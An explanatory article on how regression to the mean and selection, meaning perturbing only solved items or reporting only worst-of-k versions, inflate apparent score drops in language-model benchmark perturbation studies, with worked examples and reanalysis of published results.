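# Regression to the mean and selection effects when benchmark questions are perturbed

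## What is being compared, and what is regression to the mean?

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with reference answers, and a language model's score is the share it answers correctly. A high score can be misleading because the questions may have leaked into the training data, or the model may rely on quirks of their wording. Researchers therefore change the questions slightly, in ways that should not affect their difficulty, and check whether the score falls. A fall may mean that the model's skill is fragile, as many researchers conclude, but it can also happen when the changes had no effect, if the researchers chose the questions or the changes based on results that were partly luck. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

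Suppose a researcher asks a model how many rolls a baker has left after filling 6 trays with 12 rolls each and selling 15. The model correctly answers 57. The researcher then changes the numbers to 8 trays of 14 rolls, with 27 sold, and the model answers 95 instead of 85. From these two answers, we can't tell whether the model had memorised the original and can't really do the sum, or whether it gets problems of this kind right about four times in five, whatever the numbers, and happened to get this one wrong.

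An *item* is one benchmark question with its reference answer. A *perturbation* is a change to an item, such as new names, numbers or wording, that is meant to leave the skill it tests the same. The *baseline run* is the run on the original items, and researchers compare the perturbed run against it. A *flip* is a change in one item's result between two runs, either from right to wrong (a loss, as in the baker problem) or from wrong to right (a gain).

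The *solve probability*, θ, is the chance that a given model answers a given item correctly. It can be defined over repeated attempts at the identical prompt or over equivalent versions of the item. The two can differ a good deal, so the term always needs a qualifier. In *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) call the version-based kind "accessibility" and estimate it as the share of right answers across at least five wordings of the same question.

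### Why a right answer is partly luck

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The software then usually draws one at random, and a setting called temperature controls how likely it is to draw an improbable token. At temperature 0, the software always picks the most likely token (greedy decoding), so the same prompt should give the same text every time.

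A language model often gives different answers to the same prompt, even when it always picks the most likely token. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by Horace He at the AI laboratory Thinking Machines, explains the main reason. Computers round off after each addition, so the sum of a long list of numbers can depend on the order in which they are added. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects that order. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, so other people's requests change the last decimals of the calculation. When two tokens are almost equally likely, that change can be enough to make the model pick the other one, and the text differs from that point on.

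Thinking Machines sent the same request, about the physicist Richard Feynman, to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". With routines rewritten to add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical throughout, but one test job took 42 seconds instead of 26. Users of commercial services mostly can't avoid the variation. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) points out that Google describes its outputs at temperature 0 as only "mostly" deterministic.

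Which version of a question the model gets is also a matter of luck. The baker problem could have used thousands of other numbers, and the model would solve some versions and miss others. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *What Does Your Benchmark Really Measure?*, write an observed result as the sum of the model's true performance on the question, a bonus or penalty from the particular phrasing, and random error. On this view, the benchmark's own wording is one draw among many, and it may have been lucky or unlucky for the model being tested.

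Jo and Wilson tested seven small open models on eight tasks, comparing the score on the original wording with the average over many perturbed versions. In 38 of the 56 model-task combinations, the original score differed systematically from that average, by as much as 15 percentage points and in no consistent direction. So even without selection, a study can find a sizeable shift when it replaces one wording with others. But if wording luck is the only cause, scores should not fall for model after model.

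### Rerun noise and redraw noise

Two sources of chance are worth distinguishing. *Rerun noise* is variation in correctness when the same model answers the identical prompt again, caused by random sampling and rounding. *Redraw noise* is variation in correctness when another version, no harder on average, replaces the item.

Psychologists who design tests for people have long made the same distinction, between test-retest reliability and parallel-forms reliability. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, apply it to current models, though they measure a preference (how a model chooses between a sure payment and a gamble) rather than correctness. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, uses "prediction noise" for the variation when a model answers the same question again, and "data noise" for the variation that comes from which questions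 were drawn. Redraw noise falls between the two, because the question stays the same and only its version changes.

Greedy decoding usually removes most of the rerun noise, but it removes none of the redraw noise. If decoding is greedy and the underlying computation is perfectly repeatable, the model will give 57 for the 6-tray problem and 95 for the 8-tray problem every time. The choice of 8 trays rather than 7 or 9 was still a random draw, so chance can affect the result even when every rerun gives the same answer.

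Faghih and colleagues measured both kinds of noise. Four models answered questions from three benchmarks in seven equivalent wordings each, five times per wording, at temperature 0.7. In 11 of the 12 model-benchmark pairings, answers to different wordings disagreed in correctness more often than repeated answers to one wording. For Qwen-3 8B on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the disagreement rates were 17.2% across wordings and 6.6% across repeats. Under greedy decoding, repeats of one wording disagreed in 0.2 to 4.9% of cases, while different wordings still disagreed in up to 16.4%. Paraphrases that changed a question's meaning are unlikely to explain the gap, because human annotators agreed with the automatic check for equal meaning on 97 to 98% of the pairs they saw.

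Several other groups have counted how often results change when the prompt stays the same. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) covers models that grade other models' answers. *HEPToolBench 1.2* (2026), a test of how well models operate particle physics software, includes five identical runs of ten model set-ups. In *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025) asked each model the multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Redux, a general knowledge benchmark, ten times. The table shows these counts alongside those from greedy reruns by Faghih and colleagues on GSM8K, a collection of school-level maths word problems.

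| Source | Model and setting | What counts as a change | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faghih and colleagues | GPT-4.1-Mini, GSM8K, greedy | Correctness differs between two runs | 1.2% |
| Faghih and colleagues | Gemma-3 4B, GSM8K, greedy | Correctness differs between two runs | 2.3% |
| *The Coin Flip Judge?* | GPT-4o-mini as judge | Verdict flips on repetition | 13.3% at temperature 1, 2.8% at 0 |
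| *The Coin Flip Judge?* | GPT-4.1-mini as judge | Verdict flips on repetition | 13.9% at temperature 1, 7.9% at 0 |
| *HEPToolBench 1.2* | Ten set-ups, 28 tasks each | Pass or fail changes at least once in five runs | 17.5% (49 of 280) |
| Pinhanez and colleagues | Llama-3-8B, MMLU-Redux, temperature 0.3 | Fewer than nine of ten answers agree | 47% |
| Pinhanez and colleagues | Llama-3.3-70B, MMLU-Redux, temperature 0.3 | Fewer than nine of ten answers agree | 2% |

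The rates are not directly comparable, because ten runs offer more chances for a change than two. Still, the larger Llama model is far steadier than the small one. For the judge GPT-4.1-mini, temperature 0 removed less than half of the flips, so it does not always remove most of the rerun noise.

Total scores, meanwhile, hardly change. Llama-3-8B answered only about half of the questions consistently, yet the standard deviation of its accuracy over the ten runs was 0.4 percentage points. In the GSM8K reruns, about as many answers flipped from right to wrong as from wrong to right. Losses and gains cancel over the whole benchmark as long as nobody selects items by their results.

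### Galton's heights and ten heads in a row

In 1886 Francis Galton published "Regression towards Mediocrity in Hereditary Stature", a study of the heights of parents and their grown children. Unusually tall parents had children who were taller than average, but by less than the parents were. Galton estimated that the children's difference from the average was about two thirds of their parents', so parents three inches above the average would have children about two inches above it. The children of short parents were also closer to the average than their parents were.

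Regression to the mean appears whenever two measurements are imperfectly correlated and someone selects the extreme cases on one of them. Galton thought it occurred in human height because a child inherits partly from remoter ancestors, who are more ordinary, but no such cause is needed. The pattern also appears in the other direction, since unusually tall children have parents who are, on average, less exceptional than they are, even though children do not influence their parents' height.

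For example, if we toss 1,024 fair coins ten times each, on average one of them will land heads all ten times. If we toss that coin ten more times, we should expect about five heads, because the coin hasn't changed, and the chance of another ten heads is 1 in 1,024. If someone polished the coin between the two rounds, the record would show ten heads before polishing and about five after, and we might wrongly conclude that polishing caused the drop.

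The regression fallacy is crediting an intervention with a change that selection alone would have produced. For example, authorities tend to install speed cameras where accidents have recently been unusually frequent, so some of the later fall in accidents would have happened without the cameras. The cameras may well save lives, but a simple before-and-after comparison overstates how many.

Benchmark items are more like a mix of fair and biased coins than a set of fair ones. If we add one two-headed coin to the 1,024 fair coins, we expect two coins to land heads ten times in the first round, the two-headed one and a lucky fair one. In the next round, those two will average about 7.5 heads, instead of the 5 expected from a fair coin. The drop is smaller when more of the selected coins got their ten heads through bias rather than luck.

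Regression to the mean requires selection on a noisy measurement, followed by a fresh measurement. It doesn't occur if we toss all the coins again without selecting any, or if we select only two-headed coins, whose results involve no luck. A perturbed run is always a fresh measurement, because a new version of a question introduces redraw noise even under greedy decoding. A study that perturbs only the items its model has just solved therefore meets both requirements.

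Comparisons between models show a similar pattern in individual items. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) compared two pairs of models, one from the Llama family and one from the Qwen family. It reports that items with low baseline accuracy mostly improved, items with high baseline accuracy mostly got worse, and items in the middle went both ways. The same data can contain both regression and real change. Llama 3.1 got worse in physics and Qwen 3 in law, which regression does not explain, because it should not affect one subject more than another.

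### Two selections and one example

Selection can enter a perturbation study in two places. Researchers may perturb only the items the model solved at baseline, which puts lucky answers into the "before" score. Or they may try many perturbations and report the ones that hurt performance, which puts unlucky answers into the "after" score. Either kind of selection widens the gap between the two scores, even if the perturbations have no effect.

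An invented benchmark gives the problem a size. It has 1,000 items, and the model's average score is 80%. The solve probability θ, here the chance of a right answer over equivalent versions of an item, varies from item to item. For about 344 items it is above 0.9. For about 594 it lies between 0.5 and 0.9, and for the remaining 62 or so it is below 0.5. (Statisticians would write this spread as Beta(4,1), a curve that climbs steeply towards 1 and has its mean at 0.8.)

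In a baseline run, this model solves about 800 items. About 25 of these are from the hard group, which it usually fails. Of the 200 items it misses, about 162 are items it would usually get right. If every item is replaced with a new, equally hard version, the model will again solve about 800, but the set of items it solves will be different.

The example is noisier than several real benchmarks. Two versions of an item give different results with probability 2θ(1−θ), which averages about 27% here, compared with the 17.2% measured for Qwen-3 8B on TruthfulQA. Real benchmarks also tend to contain many items that a model never misses. When Faghih and colleagues tested models on GSM8K, the median model solved 78% of the questions in every wording they tried. False drops calculated from the example will therefore be somewhat high for a capable model on an easy benchmark.

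## How large a drop appears if only solved items are perturbed?

Suppose a researcher runs the model once on the invented benchmark, keeps the 800 items it solves, and replaces each with a new version that is no harder. The baseline score on the kept items is 100% because the researcher kept only solved items. The model will score about 83% on the new versions. This 17-point difference is a *null drop*, the fall in score that appears when the perturbation has no effect. Its size depends on how the solve probability θ varies between items.

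### The formula and its limit

The model solves an item in the baseline run with probability θ. It solves the item in both the baseline run and a second run with probability θ × θ, as long as luck in one run has no bearing on luck in the other. Over the whole benchmark, the model therefore solves a share μ of the items in the baseline run, where μ is the mean of θ. It solves a share E[θ²], the mean of the squares, in both runs. Of the items it has solved once, it will solve a fraction E[θ²]/μ again, so

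null drop = 1 − E[θ²]/μ.

The square of a number between 0 and 1 is smaller than the number, so E[θ²] is below μ unless every θ is exactly 0 or 1. The null drop is therefore zero only if the model never misses an item it can solve at all, and real models do miss such items. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026) found that even among problems a model had answered correctly, its answers tended to vary more under perturbation when other models found the problem hard.

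The null drop is also at most 1 − μ. The variance of θ, E[θ²] − μ², can't be negative, so the chance of solving a solved item again, E[θ²]/μ, is at least μ. Less formally, a correct answer doesn't suggest that an item is harder than average, so we shouldn't expect the model to score lower on the solved items next time than on the whole benchmark.

### The 1,000 items, run twice

For the Beta(4,1) spread of the example, the mean of the squares is (4 × 5)/(5 × 6), or two thirds. The expected counts for two runs are:

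| | Right in second run | Wrong in second run | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right in baseline run | 667 | 133 | 800 |
| Wrong in baseline run | 133 | 67 | 200 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

Of the 800 solved items, the model solves 667 again and misses 133, a null drop of 16.7 points. It also solves 133 of the 200 items it missed the first time, so its total accuracy stays at 80%. A researcher who perturbs only the solved items sees only the top row of the table, which leaves out these newly solved items.

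Just over 100 of the 133 losses come from the large middle group of items, with θ between 0.5 and 0.9, which the model usually solves. Only about 15 come from items with θ below 0.5, which are hard items that the model happened to get right once. Removing these hard items would therefore leave most of the null drop in place.

The cancellation appears in real data when researchers keep every item. *Is This Your Final Answer?* (2026) had 26 models each answer every question in a high school statistics test 30 times with the original prompt and 30 times with a perturbed prompt. The differences in the number of right answers between the two prompts centred near zero.

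Zhang and Long (2026) measured the effect of selection in *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?* by reanalysing a benchmark that runs coding agents with and without "skills", folders of instructions and scripts that an agent can load. The comparison has the same form as a perturbation test, although adding a skill isn't a perturbation in the sense used here. They repeatedly split the runs at random and used one part to select the agent-task combinations that scored at least 80% without the skill, about 279 per split. On those same runs, adding the skill seemed to lower the score by 16.1 percentage points. Almost all of that drop came from the selection, because on the held-out runs the skill lowered the score by only 0.5 points, with a 95% interval from a loss of 4.0 to a gain of 3.1.

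### Perturbing only the failed items

The same mistake can make a useless perturbation look helpful. If the researcher perturbs only the 200 items the model missed, the score rises from 0% to about 67%. The same number of items, 133, moves in each direction, but this false gain is four times the null drop because the gains are divided by 200 items and the losses by 800.

In Zhang and Long's data, the agent scored zero in every run without the skill in 823 combinations, so its score could not fall when the skill was added. It rose in 365 of them and stayed at zero in 458. In another 259 combinations, the agent already had a perfect score without the skill, which left no room for improvement. With the skill, its score fell in 66 of these and stayed the same in 193. Skills raised the average score from 30% to 49% overall, so many of the 365 gains are probably real, but the count alone isn't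 enough to distinguish them from gains that came from running the agent again.

A single flip shows that θ for that item lies strictly between 0 and 1, but not which of the two results is typical. *The Wording Effect* (2026), which tests rephrased problems in both directions, goes further. It describes a gain as a capability that the original wording was hiding, and a loss as apparent success that depended on a choice of wording. Yet the running example has 133 gains and 133 losses even though neither set of wordings is easier than the other.

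The false gain is even larger when each missed item is retried several times. *Speed is Confidence* (2026) tested a model on eight digit-swapped versions of each of 2,037 Sudoku-style puzzles it had failed. The model solved at least one version of 1,820 of the puzzles, or 89.3%. In the running example, the model would solve at least one of eight fresh versions for about 199 of the 200 missed items. The puzzle result is good evidence for the paper's conclusion that most of the failures were not limits of the model's capability, but it would be poor evidence that swapping digits makes puzzles easier.

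### Requiring several correct runs

One remedy is to run the baseline k times and keep only the items that the model solves every time. Items solved by luck are then less likely to be kept. The formula for the drop becomes 1 − E[θᵏ⁺¹]/E[θᵏ], the chance that the model fails the next attempt at an item after k successes.

If θ starts out as Beta(a, b) and the model succeeds in u of m attempts, the updated distribution is Beta(a + u, b + m − u). *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?* (2026) uses this rule to estimate success probabilities from a few attempts. After k successes in k runs, Beta(4, 1) becomes Beta(4 + k, 1), which has mean (4 + k)/(5 + k), so the null drop is 1/(5 + k).

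| Correct baseline runs required | Items kept | Null drop (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 800 | 16.7 |
| 3 of 3 | 571 | 12.5 |
| 5 of 5 | 444 | 10.0 |
| 10 of 10 | 286 | 6.7 |

Requiring more correct runs per item lowers the null drop only slowly and quickly reduces the number of items left in the benchmark. To lower the drop to one point, the researcher would have to keep only items answered correctly in all 95 of 95 runs, which would leave about 40 items.

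*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) derives a similar result for image collections. Other researchers had built a new test set from images that annotators accepted as often as those in an older set. Each image had only a few annotators, so some images got in by luck. In a simple model, the new collection is a mixture of the images the researchers wanted and images from the unselected pool. The pool's share is (α + β)/(n + α + β), which falls as n grows but never reaches zero. Here n is the number of annotators per image, and α and β are the parameters of the pool's Beta distribution.

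The running example has the same weights. After k successes, the expected score is a weighted average of 100%, with weight k/(k + 5), and the benchmark average of 80%, with weight 5/(k + 5). A single success moves the estimate only one sixth of the way from 80% to 100%.

Real counts show the same slow decline. *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (2026), a set of 200 multiple-choice questions about the output of a chemistry simulator, reports four runs of GPT-5.1 with a file-reading tool. The model answered 40 questions correctly in none of the runs, 44 in one, 34 in two, 40 in three and 42 in all four. Comparing each of the 400 right answers with the three other runs of the same question gives 1,200 comparisons. The other run was also right in 812 of them, so the null drop is about 32 points. There are 208 ways to pick three right answers to the same question, and the remaining run was also right in 168 of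 them, so the null drop after three successes out of three is still about 19 points.

The drop also depends on whether the k baseline runs reword the items. The figures for the running example assume that each run uses a fresh version of every item, because θ there is defined over versions. If all k runs use the original wording, they filter out only rerun noise, and an item whose wording happens to suit the model will pass every time. With perfectly repeatable greedy decoding, ten runs on the same wording give identical answers, so requiring ten correct answers selects the same items as requiring one, and the null drop is still 16.7 points.

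### Accuracy alone does not fix the drop

An accuracy of 80% limits the null drop to 20 points but does not determine its size. Three benchmarks with this average illustrate this. In the first, every item has θ = 0.8. The second is the running example. In the third, the model always solves 800 items and never solves the other 200.

| Spread of θ (mean 0.8) | Solved again, of 800 | Null drop after 1 of 1 | After 3 of 3 | After 10 of 10 |
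|---|---|---|---|---|
| All items at 0.8 | 640 | 20 points | 20 points | 20 points |
| Beta(4,1) | 667 | 16.7 points | 12.5 points | 6.7 points |
| 80% of items at 1, the rest at 0 | 800 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When all items are equally hard, repeated success doesn't help, because it carries no information about which items are easier. In an example from Zhang and Long, an agent that passes a task with probability 0.7 will pass three times in a row about 34% of the time. Its record is then 100%, but its chance of passing the next run is still 70%.

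The spread enters the formula through the *intraclass correlation* ρ, the share of the variation in right and wrong answers that comes from lasting differences between items rather than luck within them. It equals the variance of θ divided by μ(1 − μ), and the null drop becomes (1 − μ)(1 − ρ). The solved items start 1 − μ above the average and keep a fraction ρ of that lead. In the running example ρ is one sixth, so the solved items keep 3.3 of their 20 points, whereas Galton's tall parents passed on about two thirds of their extra height.

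Measured values of ρ tend to be much higher than one sixth. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) found values from 0.59 to 0.95 across models on a code benchmark. For a model with 80% accuracy, those values would give a null drop of 1 to 8 points.

Two other papers report enough to calculate the null drop for specific models. *Beyond the Mean* gives the accuracy and intraclass correlation of its four models on 2,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) reports eight runs of a small coding agent on 128 tasks and attributes 34% of the variance to luck within tasks. The table lists these results beside the GPT-5.1 counts, with the null drop calculated from the published figures.

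| Source | Model | Accuracy | Upper limit (points) | Null drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Beyond the Mean* | Qwen 3 8B | 47.7% | 52.3 | 2 |
| *Beyond the Mean* | Qwen 2.5 7B | 44.9% | 55.1 | 6 |
| *Beyond the Mean* | Llama 3 8B | 37.0% | 63.0 | 14 |
| *Beyond the Mean* | Llama 3.1 8B | 38.6% | 61.4 | 16 |
| *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* | Small coding agent | 19.5% | 80.5 | 27 |
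| *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* | GPT-5.1 with tool | 50.0% | 50.0 | 32 |

Qwen 3 and GPT-5.1 have nearly the same accuracy, but their null drops are 2 and 32 points. A stable total also doesn't guarantee that the same tasks will be solved again. The coding agent succeeded in 103 of 512 attempts in one session and 97 in the next, and 93 of its 128 tasks had the same outcome in all eight runs. But the ten tasks it always solved account for only 80 of its 200 successes. The other 120 came from 35 tasks with mixed outcomes, so most of its successes were on tasks it might fail if run again.

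All six figures come from reruns of the same prompts. A perturbation study also changes the wording or the numbers, which adds redraw noise, so its null drop would usually be larger. We can estimate it by taking half the rate at which two versions of an item disagree in correctness and dividing by the accuracy. At an accuracy of 80%, the 17.2% disagreement that Faghih and colleagues found between wordings would give a null drop of about 11 points.

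A researcher with two or more runs per item doesn't need the Beta curve and can instead count how often a right answer repeats, as with the GPT-5.1 data. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) also uses the curve to describe how success probabilities vary across a benchmark, and *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) shows how to fit it to counts of successes.

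### Easy, middling and hard benchmarks

Even if a study reports only the accuracy μ, readers can use the limit of 1 − μ to check whether selection could explain a reported drop. For a model that scores 95%, selecting solved items can produce a false drop of at most 5 points on average, so a reported drop of 15 points must have some other cause, unless the sample is small enough for chance to explain the difference. At 60% accuracy the limit is 40 points, so selection could explain the entire 15-point drop.

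Some current perturbation studies use questions hard enough that selection could produce a large drop. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) gave graduate economics problems to 38 models, which averaged 58.7% accuracy on the unperturbed versions. If only the problems each model had solved were kept, the limit on the drop from selection would be 41 percentage points at that average, 17 for the strongest model (83.4% accuracy), and 73 for the weakest (27.4%).

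The limit on the percentage drop keeps rising as a benchmark gets harder, but the limit on the number of items lost does not. Expected losses are at most μ(1 − μ) of the whole benchmark, which peaks at 25% when accuracy is 50%. On a very hard benchmark, few solved items remain to perturb, and a researcher may notice that the sample is small. Benchmarks of medium difficulty are more likely to mislead, because they leave plenty of solved items and a large share of those can still be correct by luck.

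### Can a model lose an ability it never showed?

The practice of perturbing only solved items comes from work on adversarial attacks, in which a program changes words in a text until a classifier mislabels it. *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning with Adversarial Perturbations for Defending Word Substitution-based Attacks* (2021) counts an attack's successes only on texts that the classifier had labelled correctly, so that the classifier's accuracy on unaltered text does not confound the result. *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness* (2023) argues that an attacker can't fool a model on examples the model already got wrong. Current work on language models still follows this reasoning, such as *Fragile Reasoning* (2026), which counts a flip only when the original answer is right and the perturbed one is wrong.

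It is reasonable to ask how a perturbation affects the items a model can solve, because a model that never solves an item has no accuracy to lose on it, and including many such items dilutes a real effect. But it is wrong to treat 100% as the score the selected items would have had without the perturbation. In the running example that score is 83.3%, which a second run on equivalent versions of those items would measure.

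Suppose a perturbation cuts every item's solve probability by a tenth. The model would then solve 600 of the 800 selected items, or 75%. The drop is 25 points if measured from 100%, but the true effect on those items is 8.3 points, measured from the rerun score of 83.3%. Over the full benchmark, the score would fall 8 points, from 80% to 72%. Restricting the test to solved items therefore makes the true effect only slightly larger here, while measuring from 100% triples it.

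*PHREEQC-MCQ-200* counts the questions that a model answered correctly without the tool but missed with it. GPT-5.1 had 32 such questions, 41% of those it had answered correctly without the tool, and the paper concludes that the tool turned capability the model already had into errors. The tool may well have caused some of these errors, but one correct answer is weak evidence of capability, because a blind guess among four options is right a quarter of the time.

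The apparent drop on solved items still depends on a model's ordinary accuracy, which selection was originally meant to remove from comparisons between models. Suppose two models have accuracies of 60% and 90%, both have the ρ of the running example, and the perturbation affects neither. The weaker model will seem to lose 33 points on the items it solved, and the stronger one 8. Ranking models by this drop would make the weaker one look more fragile, although the two differ only in accuracy.

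Some analyses of solved items don't need a reference score. *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) starts from 399 questions that a Qwen model answered correctly, and compares the rewrites that made the model fail with rewrites of the same question that didn't. Lucky baseline answers barely affect that comparison, because it is about which rewrites fail, not how far the score has fallen.

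## How large a drop appears if only the harmful perturbations are reported?

If researchers report only the harmful perturbations, the limit of 1 − μ on the false drop no longer applies, and the drop can be almost as large as the score. If a researcher writes ten harmless versions of every item in the running example and counts only the worst result for each item, the score will fall from 80% to 29%.

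Researchers can end up reporting only the harm in several ways. Some count only the worst version of each item, some compare several types of perturbation and report the most damaging one, and some search for an edit that makes the model fail. These practices inflate the drop by very different amounts.

### The worst version of each item

A *worst-of-k score* counts an item as solved only if the model solves all k versions of it. If the model solves each version independently with probability θ, it solves all k with probability θᵏ. The expected score is then E[θᵏ], the mean of θᵏ over the benchmark, which is 4/(4 + k) when θ follows the Beta(4,1) distribution.

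| Versions per item (k) | Running example | All items at θ = 0.8 | 80% of items at 1, the rest at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 3 | 57% | 51% | 80% |
| 5 | 44% | 33% | 80% |
| 10 | 29% | 11% | 80% |

The score falls because each extra version of an item gives the model another chance to answer wrongly. A larger benchmark would make the 29% more precise but wouldn't bring it closer to 80%, because the selection happens within each item.

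The size of this drop also depends on how the model's accuracy varies across items, not just on its average. If the versions are harmless, a model with average accuracy μ can have any worst-of-k score from μᵏ, if all items are equally hard, to μ, if it solves each item either always or never.

### Worst-of-k scores in published benchmarks

Several groups have reported scores of this kind and interpreted the shortfall from ordinary accuracy as a sign of poor reasoning. *Functional Benchmarks for Robust Evaluation of Reasoning Performance, and the Reasoning Gap* (Srivastava, M B and colleagues, 2024) turned problems from MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics, into short programs that generate new numbers. Its "functional accuracy" is the share of problems that a model solves in the original form and in all three new versions, so it is a worst-of-4 score. The "reasoning gap" is the percentage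 by which functional accuracy falls short of accuracy on the originals. The paper describes a gap of 0 as true reasoning and a gap of 100 as full memorisation.

GPT-4 had the smallest gap of the models tested. It solved 25.98% of the original questions, and its functional accuracy was 10.82%, a relative gap of 58%. Other models had gaps of up to 80%. In the running example, the same calculation gives a gap of 37.5% (from 80% to 50%), although the model has memorised nothing.

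Srivastava and colleagues found that the gap was already close to its final value with one new version and hardly changed after the third. They argue that a model is very unlikely to solve four versions of a problem by accident, so it must have solved those problems by reasoning. That is plausible for the problems that passed, but it doesn't show that the model had memorised the others. A hypothetical model that always solves 11% of the problems, and solves any version of the rest with probability 17%, would score 26% on the originals. Its gap would be 48% with one new version, 56% with two and 58% with three. This is much like GPT-4's result, although the hypothetical model treats originals and new versions alike.

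The definition also leaves out gains. If a model gets the original problem wrong, that problem can't count towards functional accuracy, even if the model solves all three new versions.

*UGMathBench* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested each model on three versions of 5,062 problems from a university's homework system, which gives students different numbers to discourage copying. "Effective accuracy" is the share of problems solved in all three versions, and the reasoning gap is average accuracy minus effective accuracy. (One passage calls the gap a percentage decrease, but the published values are in percentage points.) The best model, OpenAI's o1-mini, averaged 68.0% and had an effective accuracy of 56.3%, a gap of 11.7 points.

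o1-mini scored 68.02%, 67.95% and 68.04% on the three separate versions. No version was harder than the others, and none was treated as the original, so the whole gap comes from problems that the model solved in some versions and missed in others. A gap of this size would appear if 31% of the problems were coin flips for the model and it always solved or always missed each of the rest.

This gap is also a poor way to rank models. DeepSeek-MOE-16B-Chat had the smallest gap in the comparison (3.85 points), but only because its average accuracy was just 5.8%, which left little room for a drop. Xu and colleagues also divide the gap by effective accuracy, and on that measure the same model looks the least robust, at 197% compared with 21% for o1-mini.

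Scores fall further with more versions per question. *DynaMath* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2024) uses programs to generate ten variants of each of 501 mathematics questions with images. Its worst-case accuracy is the share of questions a model solves in all ten variants. GPT-4o had an average accuracy of 63.7% and a worst-case accuracy of 34.7%. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the figures were 64.8% and 35.3%. Both models kept more than half of their average score, while the model in the running example keeps only 36% of its score over ten harmless versions.

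*ReCode* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) randomly perturbed each programming request five times for each type of change, such as typos or synonyms. Its "robust pass" rate counts a problem only if the model's code passes the tests for all five versions. The main results group the types into categories and count a problem only if the model succeeds on every type in the category. The category for docstrings (descriptions of what a function should do) has ten types, so a problem may need as many as 50 successes to count. In the running example, 50 harmless versions would reduce the score from 80% to 7%.

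The table compares the published scores with the range that harmless versions could produce at the same accuracy and number of versions.

| Source | Model | Versions that must all be right | Ordinary accuracy | Worst-of-k score | Possible with harmless versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Srivastava and colleagues | GPT-4 | 4 | 26.0% | 10.8% | 0.5% to 26% |
| Xu and colleagues | o1-mini | 3 | 68.0% | 56.3% | 31% to 68% |
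| Xu and colleagues | GPT-4o | 3 | 60.4% | 49.9% | 22% to 60% |
| Zou and colleagues | GPT-4o | 10 | 63.7% | 34.7% | 1% to 64% |
| Zou and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10 | 64.8% | 35.3% | 1% to 65% |
| Wang and colleagues | CodeGen-16B-mono, docstring changes | up to 50 | 30.5% | 12.8% | 0% to 31% |

Every score falls within the range. The perturbations may still have done real harm in some of these studies, but these two scores alone can't show it.

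### Greedy decoding and faulty versions

Wang and colleagues used greedy decoding to eliminate the effect of randomness. *A Multi-Language Perspective on the Robustness of LLM Code Generation* (2025) still uses their robust pass rate, with five perturbed prompts, and uses greedy decoding for the same reason. But greedy decoding doesn't remove redraw noise, which is enough to produce the whole drop from 80% to 44% in the running example.

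Zou and colleagues asked four models the same questions five more times. The answers matched the first response 92.5 to 99.0% of the time, so the low worst-case scores don't come mainly from random variation between runs. They also found that GPT-4o reliably solved some variants and reliably failed others for 21.8% of the 501 questions. On a question about whether the graph of |x − a| has a sharp corner at x = 0, GPT-4o tended to place the corner at 0 no matter where the graph had been shifted. A repeated error with a recognisable pattern like this is much better evidence of a weakness than the gap between average and worst-case accuracy.

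The number of versions can also distort comparisons between types of perturbation. Wang and colleagues concluded that code models are most sensitive to changes in syntax. But when they varied the number of versions from one to ten, the drop tended to grow more for categories with more randomness, such as syntax and docstrings. Some other changes, such as switching a function name to a different naming style, give the same text every time, so five versions would be identical.

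A worst-of-k score also magnifies the effect of faulty versions. In a check of ReCode's perturbed prompts, a majority of annotators judged the meaning exactly preserved for 90% of the samples. Many of the others may have changed only slightly. But if one version in ten were unusable, and faults occurred independently, 41% of items would have at least one unusable version among five, and no model could pass those items.

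ReCode also has a metric, "robust relative", that counts changes in both directions. An item counts as changed if the model solves the original but misses at least one of the five versions, or misses the original but solves at least one of them. With five harmless versions, about 60% of the items in the running example would count as changed.

### A distractor chosen at random

An early experiment shows how to separate the effect of a perturbation from the effect of choosing the worst one. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, tested programs that answer questions about a Wikipedia paragraph by copying a phrase from it. They added a sentence to the end of the paragraph that resembled the question but didn't answer it. Software generated a rough sentence for each question, five crowdworkers each corrected it, and others removed unsuitable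 results, which left up to five versions per question. The AddSent test tries every version on the model and keeps the one that produces the worst answer, while AddOneSent adds one at random.

The scores below are F1 scores, which measure word overlap between an answer and the reference answer. The model scores are averages over the 16 systems that Jia and Liang tested.

| | Original paragraph | Random sentence (AddOneSent) | Worst sentence (AddSent) |
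|---|---|---|---|
| 16 models | 75.4 | 46.6 | 36.4 |
| People | 92.6 | 89.2 | 79.5 |

Adding a random sentence lowers the models' score by 29 points, and choosing the worst sentence lowers it by another 10. Choosing the worst perturbation can't explain the 29 points, because nobody looked at the model's answers before picking the sentence. The models were easy to distract. When they went from a right answer to a wrong one under AddSent, they took the wrong answer from the added sentence 96.6% of the time.

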